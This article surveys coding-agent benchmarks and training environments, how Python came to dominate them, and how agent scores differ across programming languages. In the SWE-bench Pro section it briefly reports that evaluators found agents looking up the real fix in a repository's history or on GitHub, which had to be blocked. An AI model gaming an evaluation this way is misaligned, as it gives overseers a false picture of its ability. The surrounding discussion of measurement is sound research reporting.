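# Python dominance in coding-agent environments and transfer to other programming languages

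## What a coding-agent environment is and why most have been in Python

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so it can work on a software project for many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers test these agents, and increasingly train them, on tasks from real code repositories, the shared folders where developers keep a project and its history of changes. Since 2023, most of those repositories have held Python code. Much of the world's software is written in Java, TypeScript, Go, Rust, C or C++, and an agent with practice only in Python may not do as well in those languages.

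### One bug, from issue to verdict

Suppose a small, invented Python library has a function that turns a text such as "90s" or "2m" into a number of seconds:

```python
import re

UNITS = {"s": 1, "m": 60, "h": 3600}

def parse_duration(text):
    match = re.match(r"(\d+)([smh])", text)
    if match is None:
        raise ValueError(text)
    return int(match[1]) * UNITS[match[2]]
```

A user opens a GitHub issue, which is a public bug report or request. The user writes that `parse_duration("1m30s")` returns 60 but should return 90. The function reads only the first number and unit.

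The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, and works in a loop. At each turn the model writes a little reasoning and one action, the action runs, and the output goes back to the model. Here the agent searches for `parse_duration`, opens the file, and calls the function to reproduce the wrong answer. It rewrites the body to add up every pair of number and unit, so "1m30s" now gives 90. But the rewrite drops the check for unreadable input, and when the agent runs the library's existing tests, one fails because `parse_duration("soon")` should raise an error and the new code returns 0. The agent puts the check back, reruns the tests and submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

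In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) worked out how to grade such a patch without a human reader. The library's developers had already fixed the bug in a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and merge. Its edits to ordinary code form the gold patch, which the agent never sees. Its edits to test files provide the tests for grading the agent's patch. Jimenez and colleagues ran each candidate task's tests without the gold patch and then with it, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. In the example, the developers' new test for "1m30s" fails without the gold patch and passes with it, so it is a fail-to-pass test. The tests for "90s" and "soon" pass both times. These pass-to-pass tests guard against a fix that breaks something else.

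Grading the agent's patch repeats the procedure. A program restores the repository to its original state, installs it, applies the developers' test changes and then the agent's patch, runs the tests, and converts the log into a pass or fail for each test. The agent resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the log counts as failed. There is no partial credit, so an agent that submitted the version returning 0 for "soon" would score the same as one that did nothing. A patch that looks nothing like the gold patch still gets full marks if the tests pass. To keep this fair, the tests must not depend on arbitrary choices, so Jimenez and colleagues also threw out tasks whose tests call a function that only the gold patch introduces, since no one could guess its name from the issue.

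### What the scores count

An environment consists of a snapshot of the repository inside a container (a sealed software image that runs the same way on any machine), its dependencies, a task description, and the tests that decide success. A separate program, the test harness, builds the patched repository, runs the tests and reports whether the patch succeeded. Another program, the scaffold, gives the model its tools, prompts and turn limit. The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o as solving 23.0% of 500 Python tasks with the SWE-agent scaffold and 38.8% of the same tasks with Agentless.

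Those percentages are resolution rates, the share of tasks that the agent resolves. Because a model's output varies from run to run, researchers also report pass@k, the share of tasks that it resolves at least once in *k* attempts. If *r*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 when attempt *j* resolves task *i* and 0 otherwise, then over *N* tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1 \le j \le k} r_{ij}$$

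Pass@*k* rises quickly with *k*. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sampled 26 attempts per task from one fine-tuned model, which had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@26 of 64.4%. Achieving the higher figure in practice would require knowing which of the 26 patches works. Choosing one patch per task, using generated tests and a second model trained to spot good attempts, gave a score of 51.0%. Scores for different languages are therefore comparable only if they use the same *k* and the same way of choosing a patch.

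### Exam, demonstration, reward

The same environment can also be used to train a model. Training on text alone is a weaker substitute. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from another 37 Python projects, without environments. A model can learn to imitate the finished patches in this data, but it cannot learn the steps that led to them because those steps were not included. Without an environment, it also cannot test whether a different patch would have worked.

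A strong model can attempt an environment's tasks, and the test harness identifies which attempts succeed. Researchers keep the successful trajectories (turn-by-turn records of what the agent did) and train a weaker model to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used only 491 trajectories, of about 19 turns each, to raise an open 32-billion-parameter model from 7.0% to 20.6% on the 500-task benchmark. The SWE-smith team made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. They kept at most three trajectories per task, 5,016 in total, because extra trajectories from repeatedly solved tasks made the weaker model worse. Their model reached 40.2% on the same benchmark.

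Some of what these students learn has little to do with Python. Before training, Pan and colleagues' largest model got stuck repeating one action on 29.4% of the tasks, and training made such loops rarer in nearly every setting they tried. Avoiding these loops should help an agent in Go or Rust too, so Python training probably transfers at least a little, though how much is harder to guess.

In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and *r*<sub>ij</sub> becomes the reward. In *VerlTool* (2025), for example, an agent works for up to 20 minutes and receives a reward of 1 if it finishes normally and its patch passes every test, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on the quality of the tests. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-rebench* that a vague issue or a faulty test penalizes the agent for a failure that is not its fault. They trained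 a model to flag such tasks, but it agreed with human annotators only 67% of the time on whether the tests were sound.

This use of environments has grown fast. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) lists the models that researchers have trained specially to fix issues. None of the four from before February 2025 used reinforcement learning, but 24 of the 39 since then have. The language of the environments therefore matters more than it once did. Even if a model's general training included a lot of Rust, the model never gets a test-based reward for fixing a Rust bug unless it is trained in Rust environments.

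### How Python became the default

SWE-bench appeared in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. They are what remained of about 93,000 pull requests, and they are lopsided even within Python: 850 come from the web framework Django and 386 from the algebra library SymPy, more than half the total between them. The best model of the day, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%, working from a few retrieved files and without an agent loop. (For scale, Jiang and colleagues put Claude Fable 5 at 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.)

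In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task benchmark behind the percentages above. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) attributes the revision to overly specific tests, vague issues and environments that were hard to set up. According to Jiang and colleagues, the 500 tasks came from a review in which 93 experienced software engineers annotated 1,699 of the original tasks. The repositories stayed the same, so the field's standard benchmark remained entirely in Python. Badertdinov and colleagues suspect that some models' scores are inflated because the benchmark is public.

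The first large training sets copied the language along with the format:

- SWE-Gym (December 2024) has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, nearly a third of them from the data library pandas.
- R2E-Gym (April 2025) has 8,135 Python tasks. Jain and colleagues started from individual code changes instead of pull requests and had a model write the missing issue texts and some of the missing tests.
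- SWE-smith (April 2025) has 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories. Its makers set up one working environment per repository and then broke the code in hundreds of ways.
- The first SWE-rebench (May 2025) has 21,336 tasks from 3,468 Python repositories, which an automated pipeline collected and installed.

Task counts are a poor guide to training value. SWE-smith is about twenty times the size of SWE-Gym, yet *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports slightly worse results from training on SWE-smith in a controlled comparison, and attributes them to its artificial bugs. The SWE-smith team had earlier found their data better at an equal number of trajectories, but they compared their result with one that Pan and colleagues had obtained in a different scaffold, so the controlled comparison deserves more weight. It doesn't show that artificial tasks are useless. The breadth of SWE-rebench,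 which covers thousands of repositories, may also matter more than the number of tasks in any of these sets.

### Why Python came first

Most coding-agent environments have been in Python partly because Jimenez and colleagues started from the most-downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index from which Python's installer, pip, fetches software. Projects on PyPI share a packaging format, and in the simplest case one pip command installs a project and everything it depends on. The team used conda, a tool that keeps different Python versions and packages apart, to make one isolated installation for each release of each project. All the tasks from that release could share it.

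Running the tests is simple too. Python has no separate compile step for ordinary source files, so the interpreter reads the patched file when the tests start, whereas a C program must be rebuilt before a patch takes effect. Many Python projects also use the same test runner, pytest, so one parser can read the test logs of many repositories. SWE-smith reports about seven minutes of manual work per repository for the installation procedure and one minute for the log parser. One author built the whole set in about 20 hours.

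Building environments in Python was still hard. Validation in SWE-bench removed about half of the candidates that reached it. Pan and colleagues spent some 200 hours configuring 11 repositories by hand, and complained that Python has no universal way to install a package. The automated SWE-rebench pipeline found a working recipe for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. Drawing on later work on 20 languages, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-rebench V2* that starting with Python took the least work, and that every further build system, package manager and test runner adds more.

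After the first benchmark, environments stayed in Python largely because they built on existing Python tools. Pan and colleagues reused SWE-bench's scripts for extracting and validating tasks, and the SWE-smith team created some of their bugs by editing Python syntax trees. Moving to another language meant building new infrastructure. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of visual JavaScript bugs, reported that SWE-bench's containers could not run JavaScript without changes and that setup took an average of ten hours per repository. Researchers also had little incentive to switch, because the SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith teams all reported their progress on SWE-bench Verified, which has only Python tasks. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had listed the Python-only coverage as a limitation and expected their method to extend easily to other languages. It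 did extend, but with more work than they expected.

### Scaffolds that could read only Python

Developers also tailored scaffolds to the benchmark. Agentless, one of the most successful early scaffolds, follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose each action. It first uses Python's own parser, the `ast` module, to turn each file in the repository into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its classes and functions. It then assembles a short map of the project from the trees. The model picks suspicious files from the map, reads them and writes several candidate patches, and Agentless selects the most frequent one. For the duration bug, the map would contain a line for `parse_duration`, and the model would probably find it at once. If the library were in TypeScript, Python's parser could not read it, and the map would be empty.

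SWE-bench Multimodal tried the four leading open-source systems on JavaScript. Agentless resolved 0% of the development tasks without changes, and needed a JavaScript parser written from scratch and new prompts to work on them. The paper dropped AutoCodeRover and Moatless because their search tools relied so heavily on Python's structure that adapting them would have meant building different systems. SWE-agent, which mostly gives the model a command line and a file editor, needed far less work and resolved 12% of the tasks, compared with 6% for the next best system.

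The low scores do not cleanly measure JavaScript ability, since every task in that benchmark also involves an image. The zero came from the scaffold's parser, so even a model that wrote flawless JavaScript would have scored zero. Language comparisons made with this kind of scaffold depend first on how well the scaffold supports each language.

### A gap and a suspected cause

When Kabir Khandpur introduced SWE-bench Multilingual, one of the first benchmarks to cover many languages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of its tasks, compared with 63% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language gap is the difference between an agent's resolution rate on Python tasks and its rate on tasks in another language. Twenty points is a large difference, but the two benchmarks contain different tasks. The tasks in other languages may be harder, or the model may have seen more of the Python solutions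 during training, so this comparison doesn't establish how large the gap is.

The other question is whether agents did better in Python because most public environments of the early years were in Python. That may well be the reason, but a model's general training data also contains different amounts of each language, and some languages may be harder for any agent to work in, whatever its training. If the shortage of environments is what holds agents back, building environments in Java or Rust should close much of the gap, but otherwise even thousands of them could make little difference.

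## Choosing a benchmark beyond Python

A score for Java or Rust depends on which projects supplied the tasks and how the benchmark's makers filtered them. How it compares with a Python score also depends on whether the same process produced both. The main benchmarks covering other languages are Multi-SWE-bench, SWE-PolyBench, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. All four keep the basic design of SWE-bench, but their results differ on how large the gap between languages is and sometimes on which languages are weak.

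### Many tasks from few repositories

ByteDance released *Multi-SWE-bench* in April 2025 with 1,632 tasks in seven languages. ByteDance collected candidate tasks and checked them automatically, much as the SWE-bench team had. Then 68 expert annotators reviewed the 2,456 remaining candidates and rejected about a third of them, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks that skip human review.

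Multi-SWE-bench has 428 tasks in Go, 356 in JavaScript, 239 in Rust, 224 in TypeScript, 129 in C++, and 128 each in C and Java. But 397 of the Go tasks come from one project, GitHub's command-line tool, and 272 of the JavaScript tasks come from the web framework Svelte. A Go score therefore mostly reflects how well an agent works on that one program. If the agent has trouble with the program's tests or conventions, it will look as if it can't write Go.

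Java has a milder version of the same problem. Logstash, a server that processes log files, supplies 38 of the 128 Java tasks. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) ran an open 27-billion-parameter model on the Java set in August 2026 and solved none of the 38. Every other system in its comparison had also failed on 32 of them. The tasks may be very hard, or their environments or tests may be faulty. No Java score can pass 75% until a system solves at least one of those 32.

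The 2025 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the original evaluation, show the widest language gap. MopenHands and MSWE-agent are multilingual adaptations of the open-source scaffolds OpenHands and SWE-agent. The Python column shows results from the unadapted scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified.

| Resolution rate, April 2025 (%) | Python | Java | Rust | C++ | C | Go | JavaScript | TypeScript |
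|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MopenHands | 52.2 | 21.9 | 15.9 | 14.7 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| MSWE-agent | 45.8 | 23.4 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 11.2 |

Python is far ahead with both scaffolds, and Java is a distant second. The order below Java depends much more on the scaffold. TypeScript is last with MopenHands, but with MSWE-agent the same model resolves five times as many of the 224 TypeScript tasks, and Go is last. JavaScript scores low with both.

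The version that Zan, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented at the NeurIPS conference has 2,132 tasks because it adds the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It also sorts tasks into three difficulty levels based on annotators' judgments, which helps when comparing tasks of similar difficulty. Resolution rates fall as the level rises. Adding the Python tasks did not make the Python comparison much fairer, because a different group selected them through its own process.

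Scores have risen a great deal since then. The MopenHands row works out to about 9% of the 1,632 tasks outside Python, while the newest overall results on LLM Stats' *Multi-SWE-Bench* leaderboard are 52.7% for MiniMax M2.7 and 51.3% for its predecessor, M2.5. The leaderboard doesn't break these totals down by language, so we can't tell from them whether TypeScript caught up or Java pulled further ahead. Go and JavaScript make up nearly half the tasks, so progress on the GitHub tool and Svelte alone could change the total substantially.

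### Python tasks from the same pipeline

Rashid, Bock and colleagues (2025) at Amazon's cloud division built *SWE-PolyBench*, collecting Python tasks by the same procedure as tasks in the other languages. They started with 377,300 pull requests from popular, permissively licensed repositories in four languages, filtered them by much the same rules as SWE-bench, and configured the containers by hand. They also excluded every repository in SWE-bench, so an agent tuned on one of those repositories, such as Django, gets no direct advantage.

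The benchmark has 2,110 tasks from 21 repositories: 1,017 in JavaScript, 729 in TypeScript, 199 in Python and 165 in Java. About three quarters are bug fixes, and most of the rest are feature requests. Since JavaScript and TypeScript make up 83% of the tasks, the overall score is a poor measure of performance in Python or Java. A 500-task subset has 125 tasks per language, so it is the better choice for an average across languages.

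The benchmark's weak point is that Rashid and colleagues did not have people annotate the quality of its tests. They acknowledge that overly specific tests may account for some of the failures on large tasks. Amazon Science has since published a "Verified" version of the benchmark with 382 tasks.

The scores below are from April 2025 and cover the full set. The first row comes from Amazon Science's *SWE-PolyBench* leaderboard, where Amazon's own product has the highest overall score. The other three agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in scaffolds that Rashid and colleagues adapted to the four languages.

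| Resolution rate (%) | Python | Java | TypeScript | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer Agent | 31.2 | 26.7 | 21.7 | 20.9 |
| Aider | 24.1 | 15.8 | 13.0 | 12.6 |
| SWE-agent | 24.1 | 16.4 | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| Agentless | 20.1 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 7.2 |

The languages rank in a similar order to Multi-SWE-bench, with Python first, Java second and the two web languages behind. But the gap between Python and Java is much smaller, at 8 points with Aider compared with 30 points for MopenHands on Multi-SWE-bench. This is partly because lower scores leave less room for a gap, but the gap is also much smaller in relative terms. Aider's Java rate is about two thirds of its Python rate, while the Java rate of MopenHands is about two fifths of its Python rate.

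An 8-point gap is also close to what chance could produce with this many tasks. For two languages with resolution rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> on *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> tasks, the standard error of the gap is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

A gap smaller than about twice this value could easily be luck. For Aider, the 8-point gap between Python and Java is borderline, at about twice its standard error of 4.2 points. The 11.5-point gap between Python and JavaScript is well over twice its standard error of 3.2. The formula treats tasks as independent, but tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger.

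The gap between languages also depends on the mix of tasks. On the full SWE-PolyBench set, Amazon's agent scored 9.5 points higher in Python than in TypeScript. On the 500-task subset, which has proportionally more feature requests and refactoring, the gap was 20 points. Some of that change is probably noise, but anyone who quotes a language gap from SWE-PolyBench should say which set it came from.

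### Why Python came out ahead

Three causes could explain the order Multi-SWE-bench found: easier Python tasks, scaffolds developed on Python, and a real difference in how well the models handle each language.

Differences between the tasks almost certainly account for part of the gap in scores. A review of SWE-bench Verified removed vague issues and unfair tests, and the remaining tasks are mostly small. SWE-PolyBench (Rashid et al.) reports that gold patches change 1.2 files on average in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 2.0 in its own Python tasks and 3.6 in its Java tasks. Its TypeScript repositories also contain about 8,900 files on average, compared with about 1,900 for Python, so an agent working in TypeScript has more places to look for a bug.

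However, task size doesn't fully explain why agents do better in some languages than others. In SWE-PolyBench, the Java changes touch nearly ten classes and functions on average and the TypeScript changes about two, yet all three agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Java.

The evidence that scaffolds affect the results is more direct. Rashid and colleagues replaced the Python parser in Agentless with tree-sitter, a multi-language parser, so that the scaffold could read TypeScript. It still found only 17.5% of the TypeScript files that needed editing, compared with 60.9% in Python. With the same model, Aider and SWE-agent each resolved 24.1% of the Python tasks, but Aider resolved almost twice as many JavaScript tasks as SWE-agent. SWE-agent also needed extra software inside each container, which did not install properly for 129 tasks. Most of those ran in a substitute container, and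 18 counted as failures without an attempt. Anyone comparing languages with only one scaffold would attribute all of these effects to the model.

The remaining difference may come from the models. Rashid and colleagues suspect it reflects how much of each language the models saw in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text and code. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) gives the same explanation for a similar pattern on 1,782 tasks, where models did better in Python and Java than in Go and C++. Neither study tested this explanation. Some languages might also be inherently harder, because a change has to satisfy a compiler or fit into code that runs asynchronously.

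### A small set from many projects

SWE-bench Multilingual spreads its 300 tasks over 42 repositories, so no single project can dominate the way the GitHub tool does in Multi-SWE-bench. The SWE-bench leaderboard lists 42 tasks in Go, 43 each in Java, Rust and PHP, 44 in Ruby, 43 in JavaScript and TypeScript together, 30 in C and 12 in C++. The benchmark has no Python tasks because its makers expected people to run SWE-bench Verified alongside it.

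Kabir chose popular repositories and used each one's contribution guidelines and automated build files to work out how to build it. About 30% were excluded because they would not build locally or took too long to build or test. Excluding slow projects is sensible for a benchmark meant to run quickly, but it probably removes some of the large C++ and Rust projects where slow builds are part of the difficulty. Kabir then read the candidate issues and rejected vague ones, pull requests that mixed several issues, and tests that would fail a valid solution, such as those requiring a particular error message.

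Most of the tasks are small. The median gold patch changes 10 lines, and only one in twenty changes more than 110. Nobody rated their difficulty, so there is no direct way to check whether the Go tasks are harder than the Rust ones.

With 43 tasks per language, the benchmark is also too small for fine comparisons. At resolution rates near 50%, the formula above gives a standard error of almost 11 points for the gap between two languages, so a gap of up to about 21 points could be due to chance. The sample is large enough to reveal a broken scaffold, and it gave a useful overall score when models were resolving around half of the tasks. But Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 96.6% in LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* ranking, which leaves about ten unsolved tasks across nine languages, too few to rank either the best models or the languages.

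### Larger changes in four languages

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a response to how easy many of the older tasks are. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, point out that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded small edits, and their gold patches average 107 lines over four files. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets:

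- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Nearly all published scores are for this set.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps it private to check later whether developers have overfitted to the public tasks.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. Outsiders can see the scores but not the code.

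Deng and colleagues took tasks from consecutive commits (saved versions of a project), so they were not limited to changes with a clear GitHub issue. Professional engineers built the containers. The team ran the tests several times to find any that passed or failed at random, and human reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

People also rewrote each SWE-bench Pro task description and added a list of requirements. The description names any new function or class that the tests call by name. GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. An agent that scores well on this benchmark is good at carrying out a detailed specification but may still be poor at guessing what a two-sentence bug report means.

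The public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Deng and colleagues published the results by language only as a chart. The runs date from September 2025 and used the SWE-agent scaffold with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. Resolution rates were generally higher in Go and Python, with some models above 30%. In JavaScript and TypeScript, they ranged from near 0 to over 30% across models. Go is near the top here but near the bottom on Multi-SWE-bench. Differences between repositories may explain this better than differences between languages, since every model stayed below 10% on some repositories while certain models passed 50% on others. The four languages are covered by only 11 repositories, so one or two difficult projects could lower the rate for a whole language.

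The most recent single-language result with a named model and scaffold comes from *SWE-Doctor* (2026), which tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the Go tasks of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. The model resolved 32.0% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent (a deliberately simple scaffold), 30.0% with live-SWE-agent, and 36.0% with the paper's own scaffold, which lets the agent inspect a running program through a debugger. The paper has no matching run on the benchmark's Python tasks, so these figures don't show how performance on Go compares with Python.

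Overall scores on the public set depend heavily on the limits and the scaffold. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of tasks in the headline run and 17.6% under the $2 limit. More recently, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tested several models in one plain command-line scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in that scaffold and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 12 points higher in Codex than in the plain scaffold. CAIS also found that agents could look up the real fix in the repository's history or on GitHub, so it had to block both.

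The highest figure, 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, comes from Anthropic's own scaffold. Wombatech, which compares published scores, lists 59.1% for GPT-5.4 as the best result on Scale AI's standardized leaderboard in June 2026. The two results come from different models and different scaffolds, so the 21-point gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

### The order of languages changes with the tasks

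Newer results don't support any fixed order of languages by agent performance, though in 2025 it was reasonable to say that agents were best in Python, next best in Java and weaker elsewhere. GPT-5.5 has been tested on two multilingual benchmarks from 2026. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports its results with the OpenClaw scaffold, and *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports its results with SWE-agent on SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang.

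| GPT-5.5, resolution rate (%) | Claw-SWE-Bench | SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 93.0 | 28.1 |
| Java | 86.0 | 50.0 |
| C and C++ | 81.0 | 34.8 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| Python | 78.0 | no tasks |
| Go | 61.9 | 34.7 |
| C# | no tasks | 44.9 |

Rust is the model's best language on one benchmark and its worst on the other. The difference in tasks is the more likely reason. The scaffolds also differ, and the model's reasoning settings may too, but either one seems unlikely to move Rust from first to last while leaving Java near the top. Claw-SWE-Bench probably reuses the tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, because its percentages fit the same number of tasks per language (93.0% is 40 of 43 Rust tasks, and 61.9% is 26 of 42 Go tasks). If so, its high Rust score reflects those 43 tasks as much as the model's ability in Rust.

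The choice of measure can reverse the order too. *LoLBench* (September 2026) gives agents long development tasks in large software systems. The best agent resolved 32.0% of the Python tasks, while the best rates in Java, Go, Rust and C/C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%, and no agent resolved a TypeScript task. But the agents' patches passed a larger average share of the fail-to-pass tests in C/C++ (48.5%) and Rust (46.3%) than in Python (31.7%) or Java (6.0%). Agents working in C/C++ and Rust often produced partly correct patches, which count as zero in the resolution rate.

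A month later, *SWE-Nexus* (2026) averaged results across 36 combinations of model and scaffold on tasks it had composed automatically from test runs. Java scored highest of the six languages, at 37.1%, and JavaScript lowest, at 12.7%. Java does well on most of these benchmarks but badly on LoLBench, and JavaScript, which came last here, ties with TypeScript for second on MultiLang. Anyone claiming that agents are weak in a language should therefore name the benchmark and preferably cite results from a second one with different repositories.

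Several narrower benchmarks cover languages and tasks that the main ones omit or barely cover. SWE-bench-java has 91 tasks, but Rashid and colleagues note that about 85% of them concern Jackson, a library for reading and writing JSON, so it is a poor sample of Java. SWE-Sharp-Bench covers only C#, while the MultiLang benchmark in *RepoLaunch* includes C# and has a companion set for Windows. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes a Rust-only benchmark, and *Longtail-SWE* (November 2026) covers other underrepresented languages. SWE-Compass tests issue fixing, test writing, performance improvement, and configuration and deployment in several languages, including Kotlin and C#.

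### Multi-SWE-bench or SWE-bench Multilingual?

Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-bench Multilingual are easy to confuse, and some leaderboard sites have swapped their descriptions. LLM Stats' *SWE-bench Multilingual* page describes a benchmark of 1,632 tasks in seven languages, checked by 68 annotators, and links to the Multi-SWE-bench paper. But the scores on that page are in the range of SWE-bench Multilingual, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 77.8%. The site's separate Multi-SWE-bench page has a top score of 52.7%. Someone who copied both the description and the top score from the first page would credit Opus 4.6 with 77.8% on Multi-SWE-bench, 25 points above the best score listed for that benchmark.

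The number of tasks usually shows which benchmark a result comes from. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300, while Multi-SWE-bench has 1,632, or 2,132 with Python included. Any result for PHP or Ruby must be from SWE-bench Multilingual, and a scaffold name with an added M, such as MopenHands, suggests Multi-SWE-bench. A citation of the SWE-smith paper suggests SWE-bench Multilingual, because Kabir asks users of that benchmark to cite it, although neither benchmark's name is in the paper's title.

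If a score is reported without these details, the percentage can still identify the benchmark. A Java score of 21.9% corresponds to 28 of the 128 Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench. It can't come from a single run on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 43 Java tasks, because solving 9 would give 20.9% and solving 10 would give 23.3%. This method doesn't work for scores averaged over several runs, for which the only safe check is the developer's original announcement.

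A score on the right benchmark may also cover only part of it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* mirror collects results for 82 combinations of agent and model on 2,078 tasks, but it has only 33% of the possible results. It ranks entries by their average score on the tasks they attempted. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is first at 57.1%, ahead of a 2026 agent with a much newer model, GLM-5.1, at 54.3%. The sample tasks on the site list the original OpenHands only for Python issues, and the adapted MopenHands for the other languages. The top entry apparently ranks first because it attempted only the Python tasks.

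### Matching the benchmark to the purpose

To compare languages, researchers should run one agent on tasks that a single team selected in the same way for each language, ideally with more than one scaffold. SWE-PolyBench comes closest to this among the benchmarks that include Python. To compare models, the choice of languages matters less than using the same scaffold, turn limit and budget for each model, and having enough unsolved tasks left to distinguish them. When testing an agent for a particular kind of software, the repositories matter as well as the language, since a company with a large Go service learns little from 397 tasks in a command-line tool. Publishing results by repository as well as by language would reveal most of these problems.

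| Purpose | Benchmark | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare Python with Java, JavaScript and TypeScript | SWE-PolyBench, 500-task subset | Anything about Go, Rust, C or C++; whether the tests behind a failure were fair |
| Compare languages other than Python at several difficulty levels | Multi-SWE-bench, with results by repository | A fair gap to Python; general ability in Go or JavaScript, where one project dominates |
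| Compare strong models | SWE-bench Pro, public set, with one scaffold and budget | Ability in Java, Rust, C or C++; skill at interpreting vague issues |
| Check quickly that an agent works in many languages | SWE-bench Multilingual | Differences between the best models; language gaps under about 20 points |
| Test a web stack | JavaScript and TypeScript tasks of SWE-PolyBench, plus SWE-bench Pro for larger changes | Whether a page looks right to a user; results for frameworks outside the chosen repositories |
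| Test a systems stack | Rust, C and C++ tasks of Multi-SWE-bench (496 in total) | Speed or memory safety beyond what the tests check; how the agent would do on comparable Python tasks |
| Estimate performance on private company code | Published scores on the commercial set of SWE-bench Pro | Results for an agent that Scale AI has not run; differences between languages |

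## Building environments that compile and run

A language can appear in a benchmark or training set only after someone gets its repositories to install, compile and run their tests. This was already slow in Python, and in C++ it fails so often that very few tasks remain. The best evidence on why comes from SWE-rebench V2, for which Badertdinov and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius ran one automated pipeline on 20 languages and published how many tasks they lost at each step and what the run cost.

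### From pull request to recipe

The team began with GitHub Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub, and copied whole repositories to read the changes without hitting GitHub's request limits. They kept merged pull requests that fix a linked issue, change at least one test file and come from permissively licensed projects. To save setup work, they also dropped less popular repositories. In the most common languages, a repository needed at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues, which removed about 80% of the repositories but only about 20% of the tasks. In rarer languages, it needed only 10 stars and one closed issue.

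The next step is the base image, a container with the compiler or interpreter and some common tools already installed. The team had a model write one for each language, or several where old and new projects need different versions. Java has separate images for versions 11, 17 and 21 of the JDK, which contains Java's compiler and standard libraries.

An agent then gets a shell inside the repository. It reads the README, the Makefile and the project's automated build files, tries to install the project, reads the errors and tries again. The team used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold with Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from 2025. The agent has to finish with a short recipe, which lists the install commands that worked and the command that runs all the tests and prints the name of each. In the dataset from Badertdinov and colleagues, the recipe for a TypeScript library from the software company Elastic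 looks like this, slightly shortened:

```json
{
  "base_image_name": "node_20",
  "install": ["npm ci --quiet"],
  "test_cmd": "npm run test:unit -- --verbose --no-color"
}
```

The pipeline runs each recipe again from scratch to check that it still works. The agent writes one recipe per repository, using the code from the newest task, and the older tasks reuse it. One Java task in the dataset dates from December 2018 and runs on JDK 21, which came out nearly five years later. Java is good at running old code, so this often works. But if an old commit needs an older compiler, the recipe fails and the pipeline drops the task.

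### What the agent has to find out

How hard the recipe is to write depends a lot on the build system:

- A Python project often needs only `pip install -e .`, which fetches its dependencies.
- A Java project built with Maven or Gradle also downloads its own libraries, but it may compile only with certain JDK versions. Gradle adds a second constraint, because each Gradle release runs only on certain JDKs and most projects fix the release they use. The environment needs a JDK that satisfies both.
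- An npm monorepo holds several JavaScript or TypeScript packages in one repository. The agent has to find the right folder to install from, and it may have to compile one package before another package's tests can import it. If the project's lockfile (the list of exact dependency versions) is out of date, `npm ci` refuses to install anything.
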